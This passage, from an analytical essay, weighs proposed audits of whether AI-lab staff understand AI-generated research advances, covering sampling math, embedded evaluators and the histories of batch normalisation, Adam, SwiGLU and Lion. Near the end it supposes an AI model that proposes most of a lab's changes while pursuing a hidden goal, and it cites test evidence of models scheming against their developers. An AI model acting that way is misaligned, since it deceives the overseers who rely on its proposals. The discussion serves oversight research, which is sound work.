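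In the second case, an engineer preparing an evaluation report finds that a benchmark score has jumped by six points. He thinks of three possible causes, reruns the test with a new random seed on a machine reserved for it, gets a normal result and ships the report. When the auditor asks whether he can justify leaving out the first result, he says he can't, but he still passes. Bodkin and colleagues think an audit should note this error of scientific judgement but not punish it, because the engineer knew what he had done and could discuss its weakness. They want a failed audit to mean only that people have lost track of their own work, and they don't want to give people a reason to hide problems.

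That distinction is sensible, but it lets some bad changes through. One of the two explanations of the 1.3 is that it helped only because the agent had set the base step size too low. If so, it would have harmed the big run. A team that never thought to check this has made an error of judgement. But if the auditor raises it and the team can discuss it intelligently, the team passes with optional advice to retune, which most teams would probably take.

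Both cases are fictional, so they show how the grading is supposed to work but are not evidence that it does. The auditor asks exactly the right question, and the colleague finds the faulty code almost at once. In a real system, the same fault might be spread across several files.

### Grades, repairs and appeals

A contribution can pass, pass conditionally or fail. It fails if the audit finds one critical gap in understanding or a pattern of weak answers about an important part. It passes conditionally if the gaps are in less critical parts or the knowledge was lost when a colleague left. A conditional pass comes with a deadline and a manager responsible for meeting it. After a failure, an executive becomes responsible, and anything that depends on the contribution has to wait. In both cases, the auditors return to check only what the team had to fix.

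The team sees a draft of the report and can ask for corrections. If it still disagrees, it or its managers can appeal to a review board, which could be a regulator, an accrediting body or an internal oversight team. The board can talk to both sides or order a new audit, but Bodkin and colleagues want it to rely mainly on the first meeting, because the team will have been studying since then. The restrictions stay in place during the appeal, so a team can't get the optimiser into the big run by appealing.

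### What a sample can detect

Auditors who examine only a few contributions need to know how many are enough. Suppose a share $f$ of all contributions would fail an audit, and the auditors choose at random. One audit has a probability of $1-f$ of finding nothing wrong, and $n$ audits all find nothing with probability $(1-f)^n$. To have a probability $p$ of finding at least one failure, they need

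$$1-(1-f)^n = p$$

and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-f)}$$

Rounded up, this produces the figures that Bodkin and colleagues give:

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

If people at a company fail to understand a quarter of what they approve, 17 audits will almost certainly find at least one case. If they fail to understand a tenth, 22 audits have a 90 per cent chance of finding one.

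These figures assume that an audit always catches a team that doesn't understand its work. Suppose audits catch only half of these teams, because some people sound convincing and some auditors are tired. A true failure rate of 10 per cent then looks like 5 per cent, and the auditors need 45 audits instead of 22. The one-half figure is a guess, and nobody has measured the real rate.

Finding no failures in a few audits also doesn't show that failures are rare. If 22 audits find none, the true failure rate could still be almost 13 per cent, since at that rate 22 audits would all come up clean about one time in twenty. If auditors catch only half the failures, the true rate could be about 25 per cent.

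Concentrating audits in a few teams also makes failures harder to find. Auditors will be tempted to do this because they need weeks to learn how each part of the company works. Suppose one team in ten understands nothing it approves and the other nine understand everything. Auditors who drew 22 contributions from across the whole company would have a 90 per cent chance of finding a failure. If the 22 came from only four teams, the chance would be 34 per cent.

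The larger limitation is that sampling detects a general decline in understanding but doesn't check each advance. Suppose a company adopts 400 advances in a quarter and nobody understands 40 of them. On average, 22 random audits would find about two of the 40, leaving about 38 in use. The optimiser would have about a one in eighteen chance of being sampled. The auditors can improve those odds by deliberately choosing important cases, such as an optimiser for a big run. But a company that had promised to adopt only what its people could explain would need another way to keep that promise, such as requiring every team to write an explanation and having the auditors check a sample of them.

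Audits might still affect advances that aren't selected for one, just as tax audits affect people who are never audited. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated system's work more carefully. They expect audits to have a similar effect but count it only as a secondary benefit.

### The pilot

Bodkin and colleagues admit that nobody has tried any of this in a real laboratory and that their rubrics are immature. They propose a pilot of at least 22 audits, in which failures would have no binding consequences. Two outside auditors would spend two weeks learning about the laboratory and then do about two audits a week, for three months in all. The auditors would spend roughly 1,000 hours in total, and the laboratory about 150, including 132 hours for four people to attend 22 ninety-minute meetings. The 150 hours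 exclude the time staff would need to train the auditors and set up their access.

Each audit would thus take about 45 hours of expert work but only seven hours of the laboratory's time. Auditing all 400 advances in the imagined quarter would take about 35 full-time auditors. A frontier company could presumably pay them, but Bodkin and colleagues note that organisations with the necessary expertise are few and small.

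Before the pilot starts, the auditors would register what counts as success. They would grade separately before comparing notes, and should agree on at least 90 per cent of their ratings. If nearly everyone passes, they could reach that figure by chance. Two auditors who each passed 95 per cent of topics at random would agree 90.5 per cent of the time. The pilot should therefore also report how often they agree about the failures.

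Bodkin and colleagues themselves say the pilot has a more serious problem. If it finds no gaps, it can't show whether the staff understand their work or the audits failed to detect that they don't. It would still show what audits cost and whether auditors agree.

*greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a trial so far. It tested whether researchers understood scientific papers, using software that reads a manuscript and an author's statement of their contribution, then generates an exam that the author takes under supervision. In a study with 31 researchers, the automatically graded scores were good at distinguishing papers that participants had written from papers they hadn't. The AUC was 0.90, which means that a randomly chosen exam on a participant's own paper would score higher than a randomly chosen exam on someone else's paper nine times out of ten.

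The result doesn't show that comprehension audits would succeed, because it is easier to tell an author from a stranger than to tell an author who did the work from one who left it to an agent. But auditors could use the same design and ask a few comparable experts from outside the team the same questions, ideally with a grader who didn't know who was on the team.

As of late November 2026, no laboratory appears to have announced a pilot, and nobody appears to have published a detailed criticism of the proposal. Most of the available objections are ones Bodkin and colleagues raised against their own proposal.

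### Cramming, dependence and blame

A team might study hard between the notice and the meeting, or read out answers from an AI. Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice, follow-up questions and the ban on AI answers to prevent this. They also say that people who won't be punished for failing have less reason to cheat. That may be true of the engineers, but a failed audit could delay a release, so their manager has a strong reason to make sure they are prepared.

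Cramming for an audit harms the sample more than the audited work. A team that learns the night before the meeting how its software treats incomplete runs has still learned what a failed audit would have made it learn. But a company that crams for 22 audits will appear to understand the other 378 advances too, whether or not it does. The auditors' best protection is the records from the time of the decision, as long as people wrote them rather than the agents.

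Bodkin and colleagues also worry that auditors will avoid finding fault with a company that pays them or can withdraw their access. The best remedy they suggest is mandatory external audits in which the company doesn't choose the auditor and a higher body certifies the auditors. Companies currently choose their own auditors. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly to be an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company, although the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

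The third objection is that audits will produce scapegoats. Bodkin and colleagues cite Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for a system they couldn't understand or control. They answer that the audits cover only what contributors ought to understand, that responsibility belongs to the group, and that the penalties fall on the organisation. They also want protection against retaliation, and they want the audits to have no effect on performance reviews.

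These rules would help, but everyone in the meeting will remember who couldn't answer. Blameless language also doesn't make the audits fair. If managers expect each engineer to merge three times as much code as before, the engineers may not have time to understand it. A failed audit would then be mostly the managers' fault, so making an executive responsible for the repair is probably the most useful measure.

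### Whether the promised evaluators will question staff

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to give outside evaluators internal access, and both let them talk to employees. In October 2026, six people from METR received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems at Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Their access is roughly the same as that of the company's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. METR had asked developers the day before to allow private interviews with staff, but it isn't clear whether Anthropic has agreed.

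METR has questioned Anthropic's staff before. It used written answers and interviews with key employees for a review of the company's pilot risk report in 2025. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*, on a section of the company's February 2026 risk report, drew on answers to more than two dozen questions. METR asked these questions to learn the answers, whereas evaluators in a comprehension audit would already know many of the answers and would ask to test whether the staff did.

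In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. Comprehension audits serve a different purpose, because they are for cases where the company itself lacks that understanding.

The terms might also limit an audit. Reuters reports that METR can't access model architecture, customer data or legally privileged information, but UA.News lists architecture only among the details that Anthropic can ask METR to remove from its publications. If Reuters is right, the evaluators couldn't audit anyone's understanding of a new architecture, which is one of the advances with the strongest case for requiring an explanation.

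OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), allow evaluators to have "discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work". An auditor of human understanding would want to question the same people, but Apollo and METR have other tasks. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and test the monitoring. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomes the assessments but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September.

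Under one of the conditions Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This would be awkward for a comprehension audit, because if a team lead couldn't explain his own software, the evidence would be a conversation with an employee, and OpenAI would have to confirm it before Apollo could publish it. Apollo is allowed to say when OpenAI has declined to attest to something and how that limits its conclusions, so readers would at least know that something was missing.

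The people designing these arrangements have not so far included staff understanding among the things to assess either. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends starting with at least three areas: the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions on those agents, and model alignment. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims, which could include a comprehension audit fairly easily. For example, if OpenAI claimed that its staff understand what its largest training run rewards, an evaluator could test that claim by questioning them.

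### Banks, reactors and open-source software

According to UA.News, Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. A closer precedent is the guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in 2011 on the models banks use for tasks such as estimating loan losses. Under it, people independent of a model's developers assess its "conceptual soundness", meaning whether its design, assumptions and variables make sense. They also compare its predictions with what happened, but accurate predictions aren't enough by themselves. In that respect the guidance goes further towards a mechanism standard than comprehension audits do, although the reviewers examine the model and its documentation more than its developers' knowledge.

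Bodkin and colleagues point out that the 2026 revision leaves out generative and agentic AI, so a supporter of comprehension audits can't say that bank regulators already require something similar for language models. The exclusion doesn't show that such reviews would fail, either, because the regulators' stated reason for it is that the technology is "novel and rapidly evolving".

In the United States, nuclear operators take a written examination and an operating test for a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They need the licence before they may run the controls, whereas a comprehension audit happens after a team has done the work, and only if the auditors pick it. As Bodkin and colleagues say, such licences certify knowledge of engineered systems whose theory people understand well, so the examiners have correct answers to mark against. Auditors of AI research don't have this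 advantage, since nobody could write an answer key for a result like the 1.3.

A laboratory could require a named person to certify every advance before adoption, as the European Union does for batches of medicine. Each manufacturer must have a "qualified person", with set training and experience, who certifies each batch before it goes on sale. However, batches of a medicine are supposed to be identical, so the qualified person can check each one against an approved specification, whereas each new optimiser is different from the last.

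The open-source precedent is the least formal and probably the easiest to copy. LLVM, a collection of software for building compilers, lets contributors use AI tools but expects them to read and review the output before submitting it, and to be able to answer questions about it during review. This applies to every change and requires no auditors, because a maintainer who gets a poor answer can decline the code. However, it depends on reviewers asking questions, and reviewers on open-source AI projects already leave fewer comments per line than they used to. Maintainers also can't tell whether a contributor got an answer from the same AI that wrote the code, since the discussion is usually in writing and contributors have time to consult it.

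## Would the advances that people made in deep learning have passed?

Auditors of AI research have no known answers to check against, partly because the people who built the field often couldn't explain their own advances. Batch normalisation, the Adam optimiser and gated activation layers, three of the most widely used advances, all seem to meet most of the description standard, but none clearly met the mechanism standard when people adopted it.

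### Batch normalisation and its first explanation

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, changed what each layer of a network passes on to the next. For every number $x$ that a layer computes, their method finds the mean $\mu$ and the variance $\sigma^2$ across the current batch of examples, and rescales:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}, \qquad y = \gamma\hat{x} + \beta$$

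The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$ during training, and they let it undo the rescaling where that helps. With this change, a leading image classifier reached the same accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps.

Ioffe and Szegedy attributed the gain to a reduction in what they called internal covariate shift. When training changes the early layers, the later layers receive inputs with a different distribution and have to readjust. If the mean and variance of those inputs stay fixed, the later layers have to readjust less. This became the standard explanation, and within three years most deep learning models used the method by default.

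Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested the explanation by bringing the shift back. They trained image classifiers with batch normalisation and added random noise after each normalising step, with a mean and variance that kept changing. This made the inputs to later layers less stable than in a plain network with no normalisation. But the noisy network trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalisation, and far better than the plain one. The same amount of noise was enough to stop the plain network from training.

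They also measured the shift more directly by comparing each layer's slopes before and after the earlier layers updated. In a simplified 25-layer network, the plain version showed almost no shift. In the normalised version, the slopes before and after were almost uncorrelated, but it still trained much better than the plain one.

Santurkar and colleagues' own explanation is that batch normalisation makes the error change more smoothly as the weights move, so a slope measured at one point remains a good guide further along and the optimiser can take longer steps. Early in training, slopes were nearly a hundred times more predictable with batch normalisation than without it. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence against the old one. Santurkar and colleagues proved some results about smoothness and found it in other normalisation methods that worked about as well, but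 they didn't test whether removing the smoothness would remove the benefit.

Ioffe and Szegedy would easily have met the description standard. They would probably also have passed an oral examination on why batch normalisation works, with an explanation that now looks wrong. Some of the explanation's predictions were right, including that training would tolerate longer steps and depend less on the starting weights. To find a problem with it, an examiner would have needed to ask what happens if someone adds noise after the normalising step, and nobody published the answer until 2018.

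If an examiner had asked for the mechanism, a strict standard would have kept a method that cut training time by a factor of 14 out of use for at least three years, and it is hard to name a harm the delay would have prevented. A plain description of what the method does was arguably more useful for predicting problems. Anyone who knew that it estimates a mean from the current batch could work out that tiny batches would cause trouble. With two independent examples, the estimate is typically off by about 0.7 standard deviations, compared with 0.18 for a batch of 32.

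### Adam's proof and its unexplained advantage

The plain optimiser, which moves each weight by the step size times the slope, is usually known as SGD, for stochastic gradient descent. Adam keeps a running average $m_t$ of each weight's slopes and another, $v_t$, of their squares. Leaving out some small corrections, its rule is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}}$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{v_t}$ makes the steps for weights with small slopes about as long as the steps for weights with large ones. Kingma and Ba (2014) reported in *Adam* that the method worked well in practice. They also offered a mathematical guarantee, comparable to the best then known, for convex problems, where the error is shaped like a bowl.

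In 2018, Reddi, Kale and Kumar showed in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* that the proof was wrong. The proof relied on the effective step size, $\eta/\sqrt{v_t}$, never growing. But $v_t$ is a running average, so it can fall after a large slope, which makes the steps longer.

Suppose, in an example similar to theirs, that a weight's slopes repeat the pattern $+3, -1, -1$. They add up to $+1$, so the weight should go down. If $m_t$ and $v_t$ both cover only the latest slope, Adam divides each slope by its own size. The weight then takes one step down and two equally large steps up, so it drifts the wrong way. If $v_t$ instead averages over many slopes, Adam divides all three by nearly the same number, and the weight goes down as it should.

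Reddi and colleagues proposed a corrected version that never lets the divisor shrink, but most laboratories kept using the original Adam. That was probably reasonable, because they average over enough steps to avoid the worst of the problem, and the loss functions of neural networks aren't bowl-shaped, so even a correct proof wouldn't have covered them. In 2026, mathematicians were still working on when Adam converges, in papers such as *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* and *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*.

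A convergence proof also wouldn't explain why Adam beats SGD on language models, and researchers still disagree about the reason. Some have attributed the gap to the data, because text contains a few very common words and many rare ones. Others have attributed it to the Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, or to Adam's ability to handle noisy gradients. *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap* (Zhang, Islamov and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these explanations, tuning the step size and the averaging for both optimisers each time.

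| Proposed source of Adam's advantage | What Zhang and colleagues changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rare words in text | Trained on human DNA, with a vocabulary of five symbols and almost no rare ones | Adam still won, by about 11% |
| Attention, which lets a Transformer relate distant words | Replaced attention with a simpler operation in a language model | Adam still won, by about 10% instead of 8% |
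| The Transformer's mixture of different kinds of layer | Trained a Transformer on images | SGD won, by about 12% |

In another experiment, they modernised an older image network in three steps. SGD was 13 per cent better than Adam on the original network, but Adam was 12 per cent better by the end. The second step, which only replaced one activation function (the simple curve a layer applies to its numbers) with a smoother one, removed SGD's remaining lead of 7 per cent. So a correct explanation of an optimiser's advantage could become wrong when the laboratory makes an unrelated change to the architecture.

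The most consistent pattern was that Adam improved relative to SGD as batches got larger. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) had found that SGD can beat Adam on language models when the batches are small, which no earlier explanation directly accounted for. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern across text, images, DNA and molecules, although the batch size at which Adam overtook SGD varied a great deal. One DNA model trained better with Adam at every batch size, while one image model trained better with SGD even with 65,536 examples in a batch.

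They also built a mathematical model in which the better optimiser depends on $r$, the ratio between two measures of how sharply the error curves. This ratio lies between 1 and the number of weights, $d$. SGD does better at every batch size if $r$ is above $d^{1/3}$, which is about 370 for a network with 50 million weights. Below that, Adam does better either at every batch size or only at larger ones. This is progress, but they sorted their experiments into these cases by which optimiser had done better. A team would need to measure $r$ beforehand to meet a mechanism standard. Their language models were also small, at about 50 million weights.

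### Gated layers and divine benevolence

A Transformer alternates attention with simpler layers that process each word separately. The ordinary version multiplies the input $x$ by a matrix of weights, sets any negative results to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix:

$$\max(xW_1,\,0)\,W_2$$

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried versions in which the layer computes two sets of numbers and multiplies them together, so that one set acts as a gate on the other. The version called SwiGLU is

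$$\bigl(\mathrm{Swish}(xW)\otimes xV\bigr)W_2$$

Here $\otimes$ multiplies matching entries, and Swish is a smooth function similar to the one that sets negative numbers to zero. The new layer has three matrices instead of two, so Shazeer made each a third smaller to keep the number of weights and the amount of computation the same. The table shows the prediction error (log-perplexity) on text that wasn't used to train the models.

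| Layer | Error after 65,536 steps | Error after 524,288 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.997 | 1.677 |
| Ordinary, with Swish | 1.994 | 1.683 |
| Gated, with no curve at all | 1.960 | 1.648 |
| Gated, with Swish (SwiGLU) | 1.944 | 1.636 |

These results work as an ablation. Swish without the gate doesn't help, while the gate without any curve provides about 70 per cent of SwiGLU's gain in the long runs. The gain is also well outside the noise, since repeated short runs varied by at most 0.01. Anyone who read the paper knew what had changed and which part mattered most. But Shazeer tested only one model size and one training setup, and reported no conditions under which the layers fail, so a strict examiner might have asked for a few more runs.

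He ends the paper by saying that he offers no explanation for the layers' success and that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence". People adopted the layers anyway, and by 2024 SwiGLU was the version most widely used in recent language models, according to *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024). *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the reasons for its success as poorly understood, and proposes an explanation based on how unevenly training progresses in different directions.

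*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang et al., 2021) retested many proposed changes to the Transformer under the same conditions. Most did not meaningfully improve performance, and those that did were mostly either minor or developed in the same code used for the retests. Gated layers were among the changes that helped, but Shazeer had developed them in that code and was a coauthor of the paper, so their later success at other laboratories is better evidence that they work.

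This is a reason not to adopt the 1.3 multiplier on its scores alone, because changes with good published scores often gave no gain when other people tried them. It is weaker evidence for requiring explanations, because many of the changes that failed had come with a plausible rationale, and gated layers kept working without one. Retesting in a different setup would have caught the failures whether or not anyone understood them.

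### The argument over alchemy

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht received an award at NIPS, then the field's main conference, for a paper they had published ten years earlier. In the acceptance talk, Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy. He acknowledged that alchemists had made real discoveries, but said they had also believed much that was false. He thought alchemy was tolerable for photo-sharing software, but not for systems that affect health care or elections. One of his examples was batch normalisation, a widely used technique that nobody could properly explain. Santurkar and colleagues cited the talk the following year when they made the same complaint.

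Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, objected within days that engineering has nearly always come before theory, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. In his view, researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than a decade because the theory was lacking, even though the networks worked. A mechanism standard would risk repeating that mistake. It would probably have blocked gated layers for at least six years, and might still be blocking them.

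In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt made the narrower criticism that papers present speculation as explanation and often credit a new architecture for gains that came from more careful tuning. The 1.3 multiplier could be an example of the latter if it only made up for a badly set step size.

LeCun's historical argument is a good one against the mechanism standard but not against the description standard. A steam engineer who didn't know thermodynamics could still find out which part of the engine saved coal. Misattributed gains are failures of description, because someone has misidentified what the improvement depends on, and an ablation or a properly tuned comparison can usually reveal the mistake.

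### What theory can predict now

The case for a mechanism standard would be stronger if theory had since caught up. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is beginning to. They are theorists making the case for their own field, but they acknowledge that theory plays little part in the daily practice of deep learning, and that building and using large models "remains more alchemy than science".

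Theory is most useful on step sizes. In the usual way of setting up a network, the best step size falls as the layers get wider, so the best value for a small model is wrong for a large one. Theorists asked how each step size would have to change with width for training to keep working in an infinitely wide network, and wrote the answer as

$$\eta = \eta_0 \times \text{width}^{\,c}$$

They worked out the exponent $c$ and rescaled the network to match. The best $\eta_0$ then stays nearly the same as models grow, so engineers can tune it on a small model and reuse it on a large one. The exponent can differ between layers, so the researcher with the 1.3 multiplier can check whether a multiplier that suits the early layers at one width still suits them at another. Simon and colleagues caution that the theory describes infinite width and doesn't fully explain how well the method works on real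 models.

Similar rules apply to batch size. If batches become eight times as large, theory suggests making SGD's steps eight times as long, but Adam's only $\sqrt{8}$ (about 2.8) times as long.

Theory can also predict some of what happens during training. Suppose the error along one direction is $\lambda w^2/2$, where $\lambda$ measures how sharply it curves. The slope is then $\lambda w$, and each plain step gives

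$$w_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t$$

If $\lambda$ is greater than $2/\eta$, each step overshoots by more than the last and $w$ grows without limit. When researchers train a network on its whole dataset at every step, the sharpest curvature typically climbs to about $2/\eta$ and stays there, even though one would expect training to blow up at that point. Theorists have since explained that the curvature stops rising because the overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter regions. Simon and colleagues report that a 2025 model built on this idea closely matches the whole path of training for several optimisers.

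That work covers training without random batches, which isn't how anyone trains a large language model. Theorists have only partly extended it to random batches and to optimisers like Adam, and they can't yet explain why the curvature rises in realistic networks. Other gaps are larger. A language model's error falls along a smooth curve as its size, data and computing power increase, and companies use this curve to plan large training runs. But they have to measure how steep it is, because no theory can reliably predict it. Simon and colleagues also list as an open problem why Adam beats SGD on language models, and call it "fundamentally unclear" why some optimisers work better than others.

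Examiners could therefore be fairly demanding about the mechanism behind how step sizes change with width and batch size. Requiring a mechanism would be unrealistic for most new architectures and data mixtures, where the best one available is often a guess that fits the experiments so far. If examiners insisted anyway, they would probably get many more stories like internal covariate shift.

### The fairness argument

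An opponent of the rule can ask why a company should accept an advance that Shazeer left unexplained but reject one that an agent left unexplained. If unexplained human advances produced the best AI systems in the world, refusing unexplained AI advances looks like prejudice. The comprehension audits formally avoid this charge because they cover human work too. But such a rule would mostly affect work the company has handed to AI, so the question needs a better answer.

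One reply is that human advances spread slowly enough for people to find their faults. Four years passed between Adam's publication and the discovery that its proof was wrong, and about four between Shazeer's paper and the widespread use of SwiGLU. In the meantime, thousands of people who had no stake in these methods tried them on their own problems. An optimiser developed by an AI agent could go from a weekend's experiments into a secret training run within a month, without any outsiders trying it. This is a good reason to wait or test more widely, but not much of a reason to demand an explanation, since people gained confidence in gated layers through years of public use without learning why they work.

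A second reply is that AI may produce many more changes than people did. Suppose one apparent gain in five is spurious. A laboratory that adopts five changes a year gets about one spurious change and has months to notice it. A laboratory that adopts 400 in a quarter gets about 80, and they may interfere with each other. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with the code Claude writes, according to Bodkin and colleagues. This volume justifies a formal rule where informal habits used to be enough, but it also makes a demanding rule much harder to follow. Several groups spent years studying how batch normalisation alone works, and nobody could do that for 400 changes a quarter.

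The reply I find most convincing is that people who build something usually learn enough to describe it, so nobody needed a rule to make them. Shazeer didn't know why his layers worked, but he had chosen the variants and run the comparisons. He had also noticed that the models trained better without dropout, a common technique he had removed. A colleague whose run went wrong could have asked him about it.

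Delegating the work to AI breaks that link. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all say that AI writes at least three-quarters of their new code. They also cite an experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues, in which people who relied on language models to write essays remembered less of them and felt less ownership of them. Writing an essay differs from designing an optimiser, but the result fits the studies of programmers. On this view, the rule requires the same description of AI-found advances as of human ones. People used to be able to describe an advance because they had done the work, but delegation means they no longer learn this along the way. This reply supports only the description standard, though, because Shazeer built gated layers without finding a mechanism that explained why they worked. It also slightly exaggerates the contrast, since people have long used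 software to search through settings, and the engineers who built a system sometimes leave.

Finally, the proposer might be acting in bad faith. Ioffe and Szegedy were apparently wrong about their method, but they had no reason to want other people's models to fail. Researchers do have reasons to oversell their work, as Lipton and Steinhardt complained, but their biases differ, and rivals readily point them out. If one AI model proposes most of a laboratory's changes, however, a hidden goal in that model could affect all of them. Bodkin and colleagues cite evidence that models have schemed against their developers in tests.

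This is the most serious difference between the two cases, and it has no good human precedent. But an explanation offers little protection if the AI under suspicion wrote it, so the worry is mainly a reason for independent tests, which a company could run without understanding the advance any better.

### What past practice could have met

Most of these replies support a rule that past advances in the field could have satisfied with some extra work. It would require a full description, ablations with properly tuned comparisons, a trial in a setup that the inventors didn't build, and a statement of what nobody knows. Batch normalisation would have passed once another group had tried it. Gated layers would have needed tests at more than one size, but "we don't know why" would have met the last requirement. Adam's experiments would have been enough for it to pass. The rule might have delayed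 each of them by weeks or months, and would have stopped many of the changes that Narang and colleagues later found to be useless.

A mechanism standard would mostly have favoured the advances where people were least aware of what they didn't know. Batch normalisation might have passed because it had a persuasive explanation. Adam had a proof, and few examiners would have checked it closely enough to find the error. Only Shazeer's advance would certainly have failed, because he admitted that he had no explanation for it. A rule that rewards confident explanations over admissions of ignorance would be even worse when an AI can write a confident explanation for every change it proposes.

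The history also suggests that such a rule should specify what to do when an explanation turns out to be wrong after adoption. People kept batch normalisation in working systems after the theory of internal covariate shift was discredited in 2018, and they were right to, because its benefits had never depended on that theory. But a team that had used the theory to design something else would have had good reason to recheck that design. A laboratory could record which later decisions relied on each explanation, so that it knows what to retest if the explanation fails.

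## Can people explain the improvements that AI systems have found so far?

Automated searches have been finding ways to train neural networks for about ten years, long enough to check whether explanations followed. In the best-documented cases, people can usually read the result and say what it does, but rarely why it improves training. In at least one case, a company used the method before anyone had a theory of why it worked.

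### How a search found the Lion optimiser

Lion is an optimiser found by an automated search at Google. The search, described in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023), started from AdamW, a common version of Adam, written as a few lines of code. Software made random edits to those lines, such as inserting a statement, deleting one or changing a number, and used each new program to train a small model for up to 20 minutes. It then copied the better programs and edited them again. No language model took part, so none of the edits came with a stated reason.

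Each search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs, and those that scored well on small models often did not do so on larger ones. When Chen and colleagues checked programs on a task about 500 times larger, the small-model score could keep improving while the large-model score got worse. This began early in half of 50 searches. They therefore required each program to beat the existing optimiser on a task ten times larger before they tried it on one a hundred times larger.

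The winner had 12 statements once software had removed those that didn't affect the output. An engineer could follow every line, but some of the lines were strange. One took the arcsine of each slope, and another calculated a hyperbolic cosine that the program never used. Anyone who assumed that every line had a purpose could have spent weeks explaining the arcsine. Chen and colleagues deleted it and saw no loss of quality. Three other statements squared a number, took the square root and divided the original number by the result, which is a long way of finding out whether it is positive or negative. After this tidying, Lion came down to

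$$u_t = \operatorname{sign}(0.9\,m_t + 0.1\,g_t)$$

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,(u_t + \lambda w_t), \qquad m_{t+1} = 0.99\,m_t + 0.01\,g_t$$

Here $m_t$ is a running average of past slopes, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly each step pulls the weight towards zero, a common technique called weight decay. Apart from weight decay, each step moves every weight up or down by exactly $\eta$, however steep its slope.

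Simplifying the program also changed it a little. The original updated its average in two stages, with the constants 0.899 and 1.109. Their product is 0.997, so the average covered roughly the last 330 steps. Chen and colleagues rounded the constants to 0.9 and 1.1, which lowered the product to 0.99 and shortened the average to about 100 steps. The optimiser people use is therefore partly a human design, but its creators still had to test it because nobody could derive the right number.

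Lion's gains were large for images. One image classifier's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, rose from 75.5 to 77.4 per cent. Another model trained with Lion matched a larger one trained with AdamW while using between a third and a fifth of the computing. Lion also keeps one running average per weight instead of AdamW's two, which halved the number of chips one model needed. The gains were smaller for large language models. In models with up to 7.5 billion weights, Chen and colleagues found no difference in prediction error between Lion and Adafactor, a relative of Adam that saves memory, though the Lion models did slightly better on a set of language tasks.

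### What the code doesn't explain

*Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimisers, calls Lion "compact and interpretable" because the search produced a rule that people can read. People can tell from the rule that Lion needs less memory than AdamW, and that its step size should be smaller because even a weight with a tiny slope moves the full distance. But the rule doesn't show why the image classifier got more accurate. Adam's code is just as easy to read, and people still disagree about why it beats SGD on language models.

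Chen and colleagues' intuitive explanation was that taking the sign throws away information, which adds noise to the steps, and noise can stop a model from memorising its training examples. As some evidence for this, they found that a classifier trained with Lion made more errors on its training images than one trained with AdamW but fewer on new images. The explanation also fits two of the limits they found. Lion's advantage shrank when they used strong augmentation, which distorts the training images and is another way to prevent memorising. Lion also had no advantage in prediction error on the large language models, which trained on 300 billion tokens (pieces of text) from a collection of 1.6 trillion and so had little chance to memorise anything.

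The explanation is less helpful on batch size, because it could fit opposite results and so doesn't help anyone predict new ones. Lion's advantage grows with larger batches, and one could say this is because large batches have less noise of their own, which makes the noise Lion adds more useful. If the advantage had shrunk instead, one could have said that the sign is more reliable when the slopes are less noisy, so Lion adds less of this useful noise.

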